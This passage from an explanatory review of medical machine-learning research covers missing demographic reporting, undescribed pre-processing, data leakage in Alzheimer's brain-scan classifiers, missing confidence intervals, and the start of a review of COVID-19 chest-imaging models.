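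### What missing age, sex and ethnicity can hide

A good overall result can coexist with a poor one in a particular group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate how poor it could be by assuming that every missed case falls in that group:

Lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share of patients

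They apply this to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial program for reading chest X-rays, which had an average sensitivity of 84% in the studies they collected. Women made up 47% of the patients on average. Of 100 people with the disease, the program would miss 16. If women also made up 47 of those 100 and all 16 people it missed were women, it would detect 31 of the 47, or 66%. For a group that made up 14% of the patients, the lowest possible sensitivity is zero, because the 16 misses could include all 14 of them.

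These are worst cases and are not evidence that the program performs worse for women. They show how poorly it could perform for women and still have the same overall figure. Readers cannot calculate the worst case if a paper does not report the number of women.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how errors differed between patient groups for CheXzero, a model that learned to read chest X-rays from the accompanying radiology reports. On a test set of 666 X-rays, it matched or outperformed radiologists on several findings, with an AUC of 0.94 for fluid around the lungs. But in a much larger collection from Boston, it wrongly cleared women, adults under 40 and Black patients more often than other patients. Its rate of wrongly clearing patients was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged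 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

Younger patients may have subtler disease, which could explain part of an age gap like this. It probably does not explain all of the differences, because radiologists who read the same 666 X-rays showed much smaller gaps between groups than the model did.

Missing demographics can also hide a shortcut. If the heart-sound team's patients with stenosis were mostly in their seventies and the others mostly in their forties, the model could score well by detecting signs of age. Models can pick up such signs without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues found that they could use CheXzero's internal representation of an X-ray to identify patients aged 18 to 40 with an AUC of 0.94, and female patients with an AUC of 0.92. Reporting age and sex separately for patients with and without stenosis would reveal any such difference between the groups, but a single average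 for all 600 patients would not.

Language models can respond to demographic details in their input. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) tested three models on the same 286 cases under eight combinations of race and sex. It found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups with a basic prompt and none with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

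### Later counts of missing demographics

Several reviews have since counted how often papers report who the patients were. *Diversity in Machine Learning* (Fitzsimmons, Dewan and Dexheimer, 2022) covers 78 papers on diagnosis from text-based patient data, and *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (Otokiti, Shih and Williams, 2025) covers 390 studies of clinical AI. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (Ong, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) covers 268 papers from 15 leading eye journals. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) covers 201 papers that used language models to detect mental health conditions. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products.

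| Review | Age | Sex or gender | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzsimmons and colleagues, text-based diagnosis | Not counted | 62% | 36% |
| Otokiti and colleagues, clinical AI | Not counted | 69% | 15% |
| Ong and colleagues, eye disease | Not counted | 46% sex, 13% gender | 36% |
| Bleuze and colleagues, mental health | 17% | 16% | 5% |
| Walston and colleagues, commercial radiology | 14% | 81% | 8% |

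The reviewers counted differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Walston and colleagues counted age only when a paper divided its patients into age groups, and they left 92 studies of sex-specific conditions out of their count for sex. Otokiti and colleagues' counts add up to 396 studies, six more than they say they included. Fitzsimmons and colleagues emailed authors for demographic data missing from their papers, so the review's figures include data that the papers did not report. Six of the review's 28 papers with race data rely on an author's estimate. The review's abstract gives a lower figure for sex, 34 papers (44%), which may be the count before the emails.

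The mental health papers have the largest gaps. Only 43 of the 201 (21%) reported any demographic information, and 122 did not give the number of participants. Two-thirds used social media posts, where researchers usually do not know a user's age or sex. One popular dataset labels Reddit users as depressed if they wrote that they had received a diagnosis, and draws most of its comparison group from random users. Such data cannot show how ill the depressed users were or whether the others had a different condition, such as anxiety. Most papers (146) used yes-or-no labels, while 46 had the model grade severity on a scale such as low, moderate and severe.

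Reporting has not clearly improved with time. Ong and colleagues found that 46% of the eye papers from the second half of 2020 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, compared with 24% from 2021, 44% from 2022 and 35% from the first half of 2023. Walston and colleagues found that newer studies were no more likely than older ones to give results for separate groups. Only 77 of the 545 studies they reviewed (14%) reported both the size of a group and the product's performance in it.

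Some authors cannot report patients' race because it was never recorded or they no longer have the data. Only two of the five public X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used include race. Of the fifteen authors who replied to Fitzsimmons and colleagues without supplying race data, seven had never collected it and five no longer had it. Reporting also varied by location, with Otokiti and colleagues finding that 56% of American studies gave the racial make-up of their training data, compared with about 7% of studies from elsewhere.

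A team in this position can still tell readers that the information is missing and that it could not check the model's accuracy in different groups, but few do. Ong and colleagues found that only 43 of the 268 eye papers (16%) discussed race, ethnicity or ancestry as a limitation.

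## Undescribed pre-processing and features in studies of Parkinson's disease, keratoconus and bone imaging

Reviewers in three other fields have examined the steps between a patient's raw data and the model, which Yusuf and colleagues' checklist left out. These steps are harder to describe than a patient's age or sex because they involve many small decisions that researchers may have stopped noticing.

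### What the three reviews found

Mei, Desrosiers and Frasnelli (2021), in *Machine Learning for the Diagnosis of Parkinson's Disease*, reviewed 209 studies that used machine learning to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people or from patients with similar disorders. They tabulated each study's aim, data, number of subjects, models, validation method and results without using a checklist, and described reporting gaps without counting them. Many papers did not give the model's settings or the validation method in the main text. Some papers on early diagnosis had no table of patient characteristics, which made it hard to tell how advanced the disease was. A few left out even the number of subjects and referred readers to another publication.

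These gaps appeared in papers that remained after Mei and colleagues excluded any study that described its methods, data or subjects too poorly to use. Their table has no column for pre-processing, so the review does not show how often studies left it undescribed.

Keratoconus is a disease in which the cornea, the clear front of the eye, thins and becomes abnormally steep. In *Accuracy of Machine Learning Assisted Detection of Keratoconus*, Cao, Verspoor and colleagues (2022) scored 35 studies on the 2015 TRIPOD reporting checklist, marking each item 1 or 0. Most items combined several elements. The median study reported 28% of the items that applied to it. Eight studies (23%) precisely defined all their predictors, five gave the complete model, and one described the whole process of building it. None explained how the team had handled missing data.

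*Quality assessment of machine learning models for diagnostic imaging in orthopaedics* (Lans, Pierik and colleagues, 2022) assessed 91 studies using CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. Two reviewers scored the studies independently and settled disagreements with at least two colleagues. Mean completeness was 63%, but only 12 studies (13%) correctly reported their pre-processing steps and seven (8%) how they handled missing data. Papers on COVID-19 chest scans also have gaps in how they report pre-processing.

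The totals of 28% and 63% are not comparable because they come from different checklists. The publication dates also differ, as Lans and colleagues included only papers from the previous five years, while the oldest keratoconus study dates from 1995.

The bone-imaging reviewers could also be very strict, finding that only two of the 91 studies correctly reported their measures of model performance. Hardly any diagnostic paper omits accuracy, so the reviewers must have wanted more than a number, perhaps a reason for choosing the measure. They may have been as strict about pre-processing, in which case a paper that mentioned resizing its X-rays without giving the final size would have failed.

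### From a raw recording to a feature

A wrist sensor like the one in a smartwatch measures acceleration along three axes, often 100 times a second, so one minute produces 18,000 numbers. Researchers usually condense these into features. In *Parkinson's Disease Tremor Detection in the Wild Using Wearable Accelerometers*, San-Segundo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) halved the sampling rate to 50 readings a second and filtered out very slow changes to remove the effect of gravity. They then split the signal into three-second windows, each starting one second after the last, and computed 356 features for every window.

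The team computed 43 basic measures, such as the mean, the spread and the dominant frequency, for each of the three axes and their combined magnitude, from both the acceleration and its rate of change (43 × 4 × 2 = 344). They then added 12 correlations between axes, for a total of 356 features. A paper that included only the sentence "we extracted 356 features" would omit almost all of this.

In eye clinics, the scanner's software measures the cornea and produces named parameters, such as curvature and thickness. The available parameters vary by manufacturer. Cao and colleagues describe a model for early keratoconus with a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 97.2%. It uses parameters from a scanner called GALILEI, some of which are not available on the Pentacam, the device most often used in the studies they reviewed. A clinic with a Pentacam could not run the model, however well its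 developers described it.

Researchers also have to choose which parameters to use. One team used 22 of the more than 1,000 available from the Pentacam, mostly those on a report that clinicians already use. Most teams made a similar selection, but Cao and colleagues could not tell why certain parameters had been chosen. Their table gives no number of parameters for nine of the 26 studies that used parameters to detect keratoconus.

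Some teams describe these steps well. Timmermans, Terranova and colleagues (2025), in *A generalizable and open-source algorithm for real-life monitoring of tremor*, published a method for measuring Parkinson's tremor at home. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2024), in *The more, the better?*, tested how cleaning EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity, affects diagnosis and other tasks. The table takes examples from both papers and from the studies above.

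| Detail | What a paper should give | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Type, order and cut-off frequency | Third-order Butterworth high-pass filter at 0.3 Hz (San-Segundo and colleagues) |
| Windows | Length, overlap and labelling rule | Three seconds, overlapping by two; "tremor" if tremor fills more than half (San-Segundo and colleagues) |
| Normalisation | Formula, and the data that supply its values | Each EEG channel rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (Del Pup and colleagues) |
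| Missing data | Rule for gaps and unusable recordings | Weeks count only if at least three days have ten hours of data (Timmermans and colleagues) |
| Selection | Starting number of features and reason for the final set | 22 of over 1,000, mostly from a standard clinical report (a study in Cao and colleagues) |
| Software | Name, version and settings | BIDSAlign, with public code (Del Pup and colleagues) |

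Del Pup and colleagues ran two of their cleaning steps with "default parameters", but developers can change defaults between releases, so reproducing those steps requires a version number or code that fixes the settings. Mei and colleagues ask authors to give version numbers for both pre-processing and modelling software. They cite a study of how changing the version of FreeSurfer, a program that measures structures on brain scans, affected the classification of patients with Alzheimer's disease.

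Studies also need an exact rule for handling missing data. Suppose a patient wears a wrist sensor for 12 hours of a day and has tremor for three of them. If the team counts only the hours of wear, the patient has tremor 25% of the time. If the software treats the missing hours as hours without tremor, the figure is 12.5%.

The same problem arises when a doctor uses the finished model on a patient with an incomplete record, so a diagnostic model needs instructions for handling low-quality or incomplete data. Critelli, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*, found that 27 of 30 papers from 2021 to 2023 gave no such instructions.

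### How one sentence can describe 24 features

Suppose a team studying Parkinson's disease writes, "We filtered the wrist-sensor signal, normalised it, divided it into windows and used the average tremor power as a feature." Tremor power is the strength of the movement at the frequencies typical of tremor. Someone rebuilding the feature has to make four decisions:

- **Window length:** two seconds, as in *Passive Monitoring of Parkinson Tremor in Daily Life*, three seconds, as in San-Segundo and colleagues' study, or four seconds, as in Timmermans and colleagues' method.
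- **Filter:** one that removes everything below 0.3 Hz, or one that keeps only 1 to 30 Hz, as in *Parkinson's disease tremor prediction using EEG data analysis*.
- **Normalisation:** a separate scale for each patient, or one scale for all patients.
- **Average:** the mean of the windows, or the median.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 features, all of which fit the sentence.

The mean and the median are both valid averages, but they can rank two patients in opposite orders. For example, a patient with occasional strong tremor might have tremor powers of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 20 and 30 in ten windows, which have a mean of 6 and a median of 1. A second patient with a steady, moderate tremor might have a power of 5 in every window, so both averages are 5. The first patient's tremor is worse by the mean, but the second's is worse by the median. Timmermans and colleagues report the median and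 the mode (the most common value) as measures of typical tremor, and the 90th percentile as a measure of the strongest tremor.

The choice of normalisation affects what tremor power measures. If researchers rescale each patient's signal to the same overall strength, tremor power becomes tremor's share of the patient's total movement, and a strong tremor can look the same as a weak one. Rescaling every patient's signal by the same factor preserves the difference in strength.

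The effect of the filter depends on the normalisation. Suppose a patient's movement has 4 units of power between 0.3 and 1 Hz, mostly from slow arm movements, 2 units in the tremor range and 4 units at other frequencies between 1 and 30 Hz. With a separate scale for each patient, tremor accounts for 20% of the total after the first filter (2 of 10) and 33% after the second (2 of 6). With one scale for all patients, changing the filter would hardly matter, because both filters leave the tremor range unchanged. The order of the steps also matters, because rescaling before filtering would give a different share. *TransformEEG* (2025), a study of Parkinson's detection from EEG, lists its pre-processing steps in the order the team ran them.

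A four-second window can separate frequencies about 0.25 Hz apart, compared with about 0.5 Hz for a two-second window, but it blurs a brief burst of tremor into the stillness around it. Even for the simpler task of recognising everyday activities, *Exploring parameter optimisation in machine learning algorithms for locomotor task discrimination* cites suggested optimal window lengths from 1.6 to 15 seconds.

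Some of the 24 features would be nearly identical, so the count overstates the practical difficulty. But the sentence also omits the frequency range of tremor. Timmermans and colleagues use 3 to 7 Hz, San-Segundo and colleagues 3 to 9 Hz, and the EEG tremor study 3 to 8 Hz. These three ranges raise the count to 72. A second team could try all 72 until one matched the published figure, but that would prove little because the match might be due to chance.

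### How much these choices change accuracy

Mei and colleagues' tables list results from dozens of teams that used the same public voice data from 31 people, 23 of them with Parkinson's disease. Several teams fitted a support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary between two groups, and tested it with tenfold cross-validation. One reported an accuracy of 76%, another 96% and a third 99%. The lowest figure is barely better than calling everyone ill, which would be right for 74% of the people. The data, model type and number of folds were the same, so the gap must come from something else. It could be the features, their scaling, the model's settings or how the teams divided the recordings, but the tables do not show which.

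To test the effect of pre-processing, Del Pup and colleagues prepared the same EEG recordings in four ways, from nearly raw to heavily cleaned, and trained four types of neural network on six tasks. They repeated each combination on 50 splits of the data, for a total of 4,800 training runs. For Parkinson's disease, they combined two public datasets with about 80 people in total. One network's median balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was close to 50%, or chance, on raw data. It rose to about 67% when software first separated the signal into its sources and discarded those that looked like blinks or muscle activity.

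More cleaning did not always improve results. Light filtering had the best average rank for all four networks, and one network did better on raw data than on heavily cleaned data for recordings from people with a first episode of psychosis. Differences across all six tasks reached statistical significance for only one network, so the study is stronger evidence that the choice of method can matter than that any one method is best. Because the best method depends on the task and the network, readers cannot assume that a paper used the usual one when it doesn't describe its pre-processing.

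In some datasets the choices hardly matter. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) compared 81 pipelines (complete sequences of processing and modelling steps). Filling in missing values, rescaling and selecting features once before cross-validation, instead of afresh in each round, changed mean accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, and no pipeline changed by more than 1.5 points. The data were easy to classify, with several pipelines reaching 100% on held-back patients, so there was little room for a difference. Selecting features before cross-validation can distort results far more in brain-scan studies, which often have many more features than patients.

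*MarkerScout* (2026), which searched for disease markers using mechanistic models of disease, found that the choice among the best pipelines mattered much more in one patient group than in another. It ranked pipelines by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. In one group, the ten best pipelines were within 0.002 of each other. In another, the best scored about 0.82 and the tenth about 0.65. The pipelines were complete configurations, so pre-processing may explain only part of this gap. The gap became apparent only when the researchers ran the comparison, which is a good reason to report every choice, including those that seem unimportant.

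### Whether deep learning removes the problem

A deep neural network can learn its own features from a recording or an image, so its developers have no feature formulas to publish. Cao and colleagues found 30 studies on distinguishing eyes with keratoconus from healthy eyes, and four of them fed images directly to such a network. Learning features this way removes one source of ambiguity, but the team still has to decide what the network receives.

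The way an X-ray is resized can affect how visible a fracture is. Suppose an image is 2,240 pixels wide and the network accepts 224, so each new pixel covers ten old ones from left to right. If a vertical fracture line is three pixels wide and the software averages the ten, the line keeps only about 30% of its contrast. If the software instead keeps every tenth pixel, the line stays fully visible in three positions out of ten and vanishes in the other seven. Cropping the image to the 1,120 pixels around the joint before averaging would raise the contrast to about 60%. A study that reports only that it resized the images could have used any of these procedures.

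Authors who use augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images, should also report which changes they made, how large the changes were and whether they applied them only to the training images. The type of change matters because mirroring an X-ray of a left wrist gives a plausible right wrist, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

Researchers must make similar decisions about recordings. *TransformEEG* cuts EEG signals into 16-second windows, while *Benchmarking of EEG Analysis Techniques for Parkinson's Disease Diagnosis* (2025) uses 3.5-second segments around a cue. *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (2026), a study of tuberculosis screening, turned coughs into three different kinds of image for its neural networks and searched over these and other pre-processing choices. Each kind of image is in effect a feature the researchers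 designed.

Networks also don't always learn better features than people can design. San-Segundo and colleagues found that a network trained on the raw wrist signal detected tremor less well than hand-made features computed after a step that separated tremor from other movement. A network given the output of that step performed best. They concluded that the features mattered more than the type of model, although the comparison used laboratory recordings from only ten patients.

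Published code would settle most of these questions, but it would not capture decisions that people make by hand. *A Deep Learning-Based Framework Oriented to Pathological Gait Recognition with Inertial Sensors* describes extracting the stretches of steady walking by visual inspection before feeding the data to its networks. Another team could reproduce that step only with the start and end times of every stretch or the trimmed recordings.

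## Evaluation errors in Alzheimer's brain-scan classifiers

A team can describe its pre-processing in full and still test its model on people whose scans were used to train it. This error, known as data leakage, has been common in Alzheimer's research, partly because one MRI scan yields more than a hundred slices, and slices from the same person can end up in both the training and test sets. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues reviewed the existing studies in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019; published in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2020), then ran their own comparison without leakage.

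They searched for papers up to January 2019 and found 32 that trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns visual patterns directly from images, to recognise Alzheimer's or its early stages on MRI. Six had clear data leakage. Another ten described their evaluation too vaguely for the reviewers to tell. The true share of studies with leakage could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 50%, even if the reviewers were right about the other 16. (The paper's abstract says "more than half", but its own count is exactly half.)

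The suspect papers tended to report higher accuracy. Of the 16 papers without detected leakage, 13 gave an accuracy for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, ranging from 76% to 91%. Eleven of the suspect papers gave an accuracy for the same task, and six of them reported 96% or more.

### Four routes for leakage

| Route | What the team does | Papers, clear or suspected |
|---|---|---|
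| No separate test set | Chooses the model's settings using the patients who supply the final score | 9 |
| Split by image | Puts images of one person in both the training set and the test set | 8 |
| Late split | Selects features, makes altered copies of images or pre-trains a network before setting the test patients aside | 6 |
| Overlapping pre-training | Starts from a network that has already learned from some of the test patients | 1 |

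Eight papers appear in two rows, so the counts add up to more than 16.

Splitting by image is probably the most damaging. Suppose a study has 50 slices per patient, and the team puts a random 80% of all the slices in the training set and the other 20% in the test set. A patient is new to the model only if all 50 slices land in the test set, which has a probability of

0.2⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁵

When a study randomly assigns 80% of its image slices to training and 20% to testing, the model has in practice seen every patient it is tested on. Even with only eight slices per patient, the chance that all of a patient's slices land in the test set is about 1 in 390,000. Splitting whole scans at random is hardly safer if patients come back for follow-up. With three scans per patient, the chance that the training set contains another scan of the person in a given test scan is 96% (1 − 0.2²). Wen and colleagues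 cite one team that split follow-up scans both by scan and by patient, and found that splitting by scan raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

Neighbouring slices of a person's brain scan look almost alike and share a diagnosis. If some are in the training set and others are in the test set, a network can label the test slices correctly by matching them to that person's training slices, without learning anything about Alzheimer's. Matching slices this way does not help diagnose new patients.

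Late splits are harder to spot. For example, a team might have 10,000 brain measurements, all unrelated to Alzheimer's, from each of 100 people, half of whom have the disease. The team keeps the 20 measurements that differ most between the two groups, and only then sets aside 20 people for testing. Those 20 measurements will differ between the groups by about two-thirds of a standard deviation by chance. Because the test people contributed to these differences, a model that simply adds up the 20 measurements would classify more than 90% of the test people correctly, but only about half of any new patients. MRI can supply far more than 10,000 measurements, since the scans that Wen and colleagues prepared have more than six million points each.

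Tuning on the test set also inflates accuracy. If a team tries 20 versions of a network, each correct 80% of the time, and scores them all on the same 100 people, the best will score about 87% by luck if their errors are independent. The errors of similar networks overlap, so the real inflation would be smaller. Wen and colleagues suspect that many teams also chose their network's design this way, but did not count it as leakage because hardly any paper described the process.

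Leakage can also occur when the input data include information used to make the diagnosis. *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) lists the cognitive tests in a popular Alzheimer's dataset as a high leakage risk, because doctors use such tests to make the diagnosis. In OASIS, a public collection of brain scans, the diagnosis is based entirely on a clinical dementia rating. A model that received the rating as an input would score 100% without using the scan.

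### What remained without leakage

For their own comparison, Wen and colleagues used scans from ADNI, a large North American study of Alzheimer's. They first set aside a test set of 100 people with the disease and 100 healthy people of similar age and sex, which they did not use until peer review was over. They chose their models by cross-validation on everyone else, keeping all of a person's images in the same group. They then evaluated the finished models on the test set and on two other collections, OASIS and the Australian study AIBL.

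The table gives the balanced accuracy of the best version of each type of model and, in the fifth row, of a network deliberately trained with a slice-level split.

| Model | Cross-validation | ADNI test set | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, whole brain | 85% | 85% | 86% | 68% |
| Network, region around the hippocampus | 88% | 89% | 84% | 69% |
| Network, 3D blocks | 83% | 86% | 80% | 71% |
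| Network, slices, split by person | 79% | 76% | 76% | 65% |
| Network, slices, split by slice | 100% | 75% | 80% | 68% |
| Support vector machine | 88% | 88% | 88% | 70% |

The two slice networks performed about equally well on new people, but leakage inflated the second network's cross-validation score by 25 points. A team that had relied on cross-validation alone would have reported a perfect classifier.

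The networks were also no better than the support vector machine, a much older method. Anyone who compared a network tested with data leakage to a carefully tested older model would have concluded that the network was better.

The models without leakage scored 11 to 20 points lower on OASIS than on the ADNI test set, so leakage cannot explain the drop. OASIS labels people with mild cognitive impairment as Alzheimer's patients, while the models were trained on people with established dementia. A leakage-free test on ADNI therefore did not predict how the models would do on a dataset that defines the disease differently.

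Wen and colleagues acknowledge that telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people is of limited clinical use. Doctors would gain more from knowing which people with mild impairment will develop dementia. In predicting who would progress within three years, the networks reached 69% to 74% on the ADNI test set and the support vector machine reached 75% to 76%.

### Measuring the inflation

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, tested how much of a published accuracy could come just from how the data were split. They took eight slices from each person's scan, trained three networks, and evaluated each network on the same data split by person and by slice. The data included two sets of scans of people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease, and a copy of the OASIS data in which they gave each person a random diagnosis.

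| Data | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples of OASIS | 34 | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's, public data | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Parkinson's, one clinic | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% |
| OASIS with random diagnoses | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because random diagnoses have no connection with the brain and a classifier can get 95% of them right only by recognising the person. Any team can run this check on its own pipeline. Wen and colleagues ran a similar check on noisy copies of a single scan with random labels, and their networks scored 50%, as expected.

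When Yagis and colleagues split the scans by person, their networks found no sign of Parkinson's disease. Splitting the same scans by slice, which can put images of one person in both the training and test sets, gave an accuracy of 94% or more. Reducing the OASIS Alzheimer's data from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy under the person-level split and slightly raised it under the slice-level split.

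The gap of roughly 30 points for Alzheimer's may be somewhat high. Yagis and colleagues note that their networks fitted the training data far too closely, and that better networks might have narrowed the gap by doing better on new people. But their results on new people are not unusually low for OASIS, since *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) cites an earlier study that tested several networks on people from OASIS and got 63% to 65%.

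The inflation also varies widely between datasets. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* compared the two kinds of split on three sets of brain-wave recordings and found gaps of 4, 13 and 28 points. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of a public brain-tumour collection, 79% of the test images had a copy in the training set, often mirrored or rotated. Grouping the images by patient lowered accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, perhaps because tumours are easier to see than early dementia. So readers cannot correct for leakage by subtracting a standard amount.

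### Errors that readers cannot see

Many papers describe their data split only with a sentence such as "We randomly assigned 80% of the data to training and 20% to testing," which doesn't specify whether they split the data by person or by image slice. The evaluation can be sound if they split by person, but it is invalid if they split by slice, because slices from the same person can then appear in both sets.

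One paper in both reviews, by Hon and Khan (2017), reported 96% accuracy on 200 people from OASIS. Wen and colleagues read the paper and marked its leakage "unclear", but Yagis and colleagues checked the accompanying code and found a slice-level split. Using the same 200 people and the same type of network, Yagis and colleagues got 66% accuracy when they split by person and about 97% when they split by slice. The two teams also differed on a paper by Farooq and colleagues, where Wen and colleagues considered the leakage clear and Yagis and colleagues only suspected it.

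Yagis and colleagues' paper on data splitting reports fivefold cross-validation in its results table but tenfold in its methods. The difference hardly affects their conclusion, and they published their code, so readers can check which is right.

Published code doesn't guarantee that others will get the same result. Wen and colleagues describe a team that released its code and reported 99% accuracy. Two other groups ran the code to compare it with their own models, and both got 82%. The team's 2018 paper was the most cited of the 32 they reviewed, but Wen and colleagues could not tell whether the team had split its data by person.

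Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 papers that together found leakage in 329 studies across 17 fields. About four-fifths of the affected studies came from medicine and related biology, including 53 of the 100 studies examined in one neuropsychiatry review. The total is a poor measure of how common leakage is, because it covers only fields where someone has looked for it.

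Kapoor and Narayanan then tried to reproduce studies that predict civil wars. In every paper claiming that complex machine learning clearly beat logistic regression, a decades-old method, the advantage came from leakage and disappeared once they corrected it. They could not have found any of the errors by reading the papers alone and had to work with the data and code.

They proposed that authors fill in a form explaining why their study has no leakage. The next year, the two of them and 17 other researchers wrote a broader checklist, *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), with 32 items in eight modules that follow a study from its goals to its limitations. One module covers data leakage and another covers performance measures and uncertainty. The items are meant for any science that uses machine learning, so they supplement medical guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI. Authors can use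 them while planning a study, referees can ask for a completed copy, and journals can require one.

A checklist that requires authors to describe how they split their data lets a knowledgeable referee object if they divided the slices at random. It will not stop a team from making this error if they don't know that slices from one brain are related. Wen and colleagues suspect that inexperience with medical images explains many of the errors.

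### Missing uncertainty

A study with a proper split can still mislead if its test set is small and the paper gives only one number. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. If the heart-sound model detected 36 of 40 patients, its interval of about 77% to 96% means that it might miss one patient in 25 or nearly one in four. One good method of calculating the interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

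(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed proportion (here 0.9), n the number of patients (40) and z is 1.96. With 360 of 400 patients detected, the sensitivity is still 90% but the interval shrinks to 87% to 93%.

Counting slices as if they were patients makes the confidence interval for accuracy far too narrow. If a study tests 40 Alzheimer's patients with 50 slices each and the model gets 1,800 of the 2,000 slices right, the formula gives a confidence interval of 89% to 91%. But slices from one brain tend to be right or wrong together, so the study has only about 40 independent observations. Among the studies that trained on slices, Wen and colleagues found that most reported accuracy per slice, and only one explained how it combined slices into a diagnosis for each person.

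Intervals also help readers judge small differences between models. On a test set of 200 people, an accuracy of 89% has an interval of about 84% to 93%, so the gap between the best network and the support vector machine in the comparison above is too small to show that either is better. The "±" that often follows an accuracy is usually the spread of the scores across the rounds of cross-validation. Wen and colleagues warn readers not to treat theirs as the uncertainty of the estimate. Their leaky network scored 100% in all five rounds, so its spread was zero.

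The TRIPOD+AI checklist includes confidence intervals, which papers often leave out, and an explanation of how the study size was chosen. Estimating a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 patients with the disease. Few teams do this calculation. Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues checked 45 papers from 2024 and early 2025 for *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer* (2025) and found that 44 gave no sample-size calculation.

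### Whether leakage persists

*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies that used neural networks on scans, brain waves and other data. It rated 27 at low risk of leakage because the papers confirmed that the data were split by person, 11 at moderate risk because the description was ambiguous, and six at high risk. Mean accuracy rose with the risk of leakage, from 78.5% to 91.3% to 97.1%.

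The review also reports that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. The first figure is two of three studies, with a confidence interval from about 21% to 94%, so it is weak evidence of a trend. The second, two of 21, is more reassuring. However, the review excluded papers that gave too little detail to assess, and leakage would be hardest to find in those papers.

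Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) report an even more favourable figure in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, rating 85 of 91 MRI and CT studies from 2025 (93%) at low risk. Their search only returned papers that contained a term such as "external validation", "bias" or "data leakage", which probably favoured careful teams. They also relied on the papers' descriptions of how the data were split, and they concede that they could have missed subtler leakage.

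Leakage continues among teams that use ready-made image collections. Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention*, trained a network to sort people into four stages of dementia, using 6,400 slices from a public collection on Kaggle, a data-science website. The collection has no patient identifiers, so its users cannot be sure they have split the data by person. Their comparison table lists nine earlier studies of the same task, all of which split by slice and stated no control for leakage. Two of these studies, both from 2025, reported accuracies of 98.7% and 99.4%.

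Deenadayalan and colleagues were much more open. They compared every test slice with the training set and reported that 91% had a near-duplicate there. Their network scored 95.9% on those test slices, which they describe as an upper bound, and 71.2% on slices from OASIS. They also trained the network three more times with different random seeds and got accuracies of 29%, 52% and 53% on the original test slices, half of which show people without dementia. They have not been able to explain the difference.

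## The review of COVID-19 chest-imaging models

PCR testing, the standard way to diagnose COVID-19, was a bottleneck in 2020, and hundreds of teams tried to detect the disease on chest X-rays and CT scans instead, often using whatever ready-made image collections they could download. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the resulting models, including those that predict the course of the disease, such as whether a patient will need intensive care. They set aside four out of five eligible papers for poor documentation, then concluded that none of the models was ready for use on patients.

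### From 2,212 records to 61 papers

The team searched for published papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) dated from 1 January to 3 October 2020.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Eligible on reading the full text | 319 |
| Methods documented well enough | 61 |

Of the 319 eligible papers, 254 used deep learning and 68 used traditional machine learning, mostly on hand-designed features. Three papers used both and are counted in both groups. The team rejected 215 of the deep-learning papers and 44 of the traditional machine-learning papers. One rejected paper used both methods, so the team rejected 258 papers in total.

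These figures come from the preprint. The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, has 62 papers at the last stage and reaches the same verdict. The University of Cambridge, where Roberts works, gave the same 2,212 and 415 for the earlier stages when it announced the results.

### Rejecting a paper for one omission

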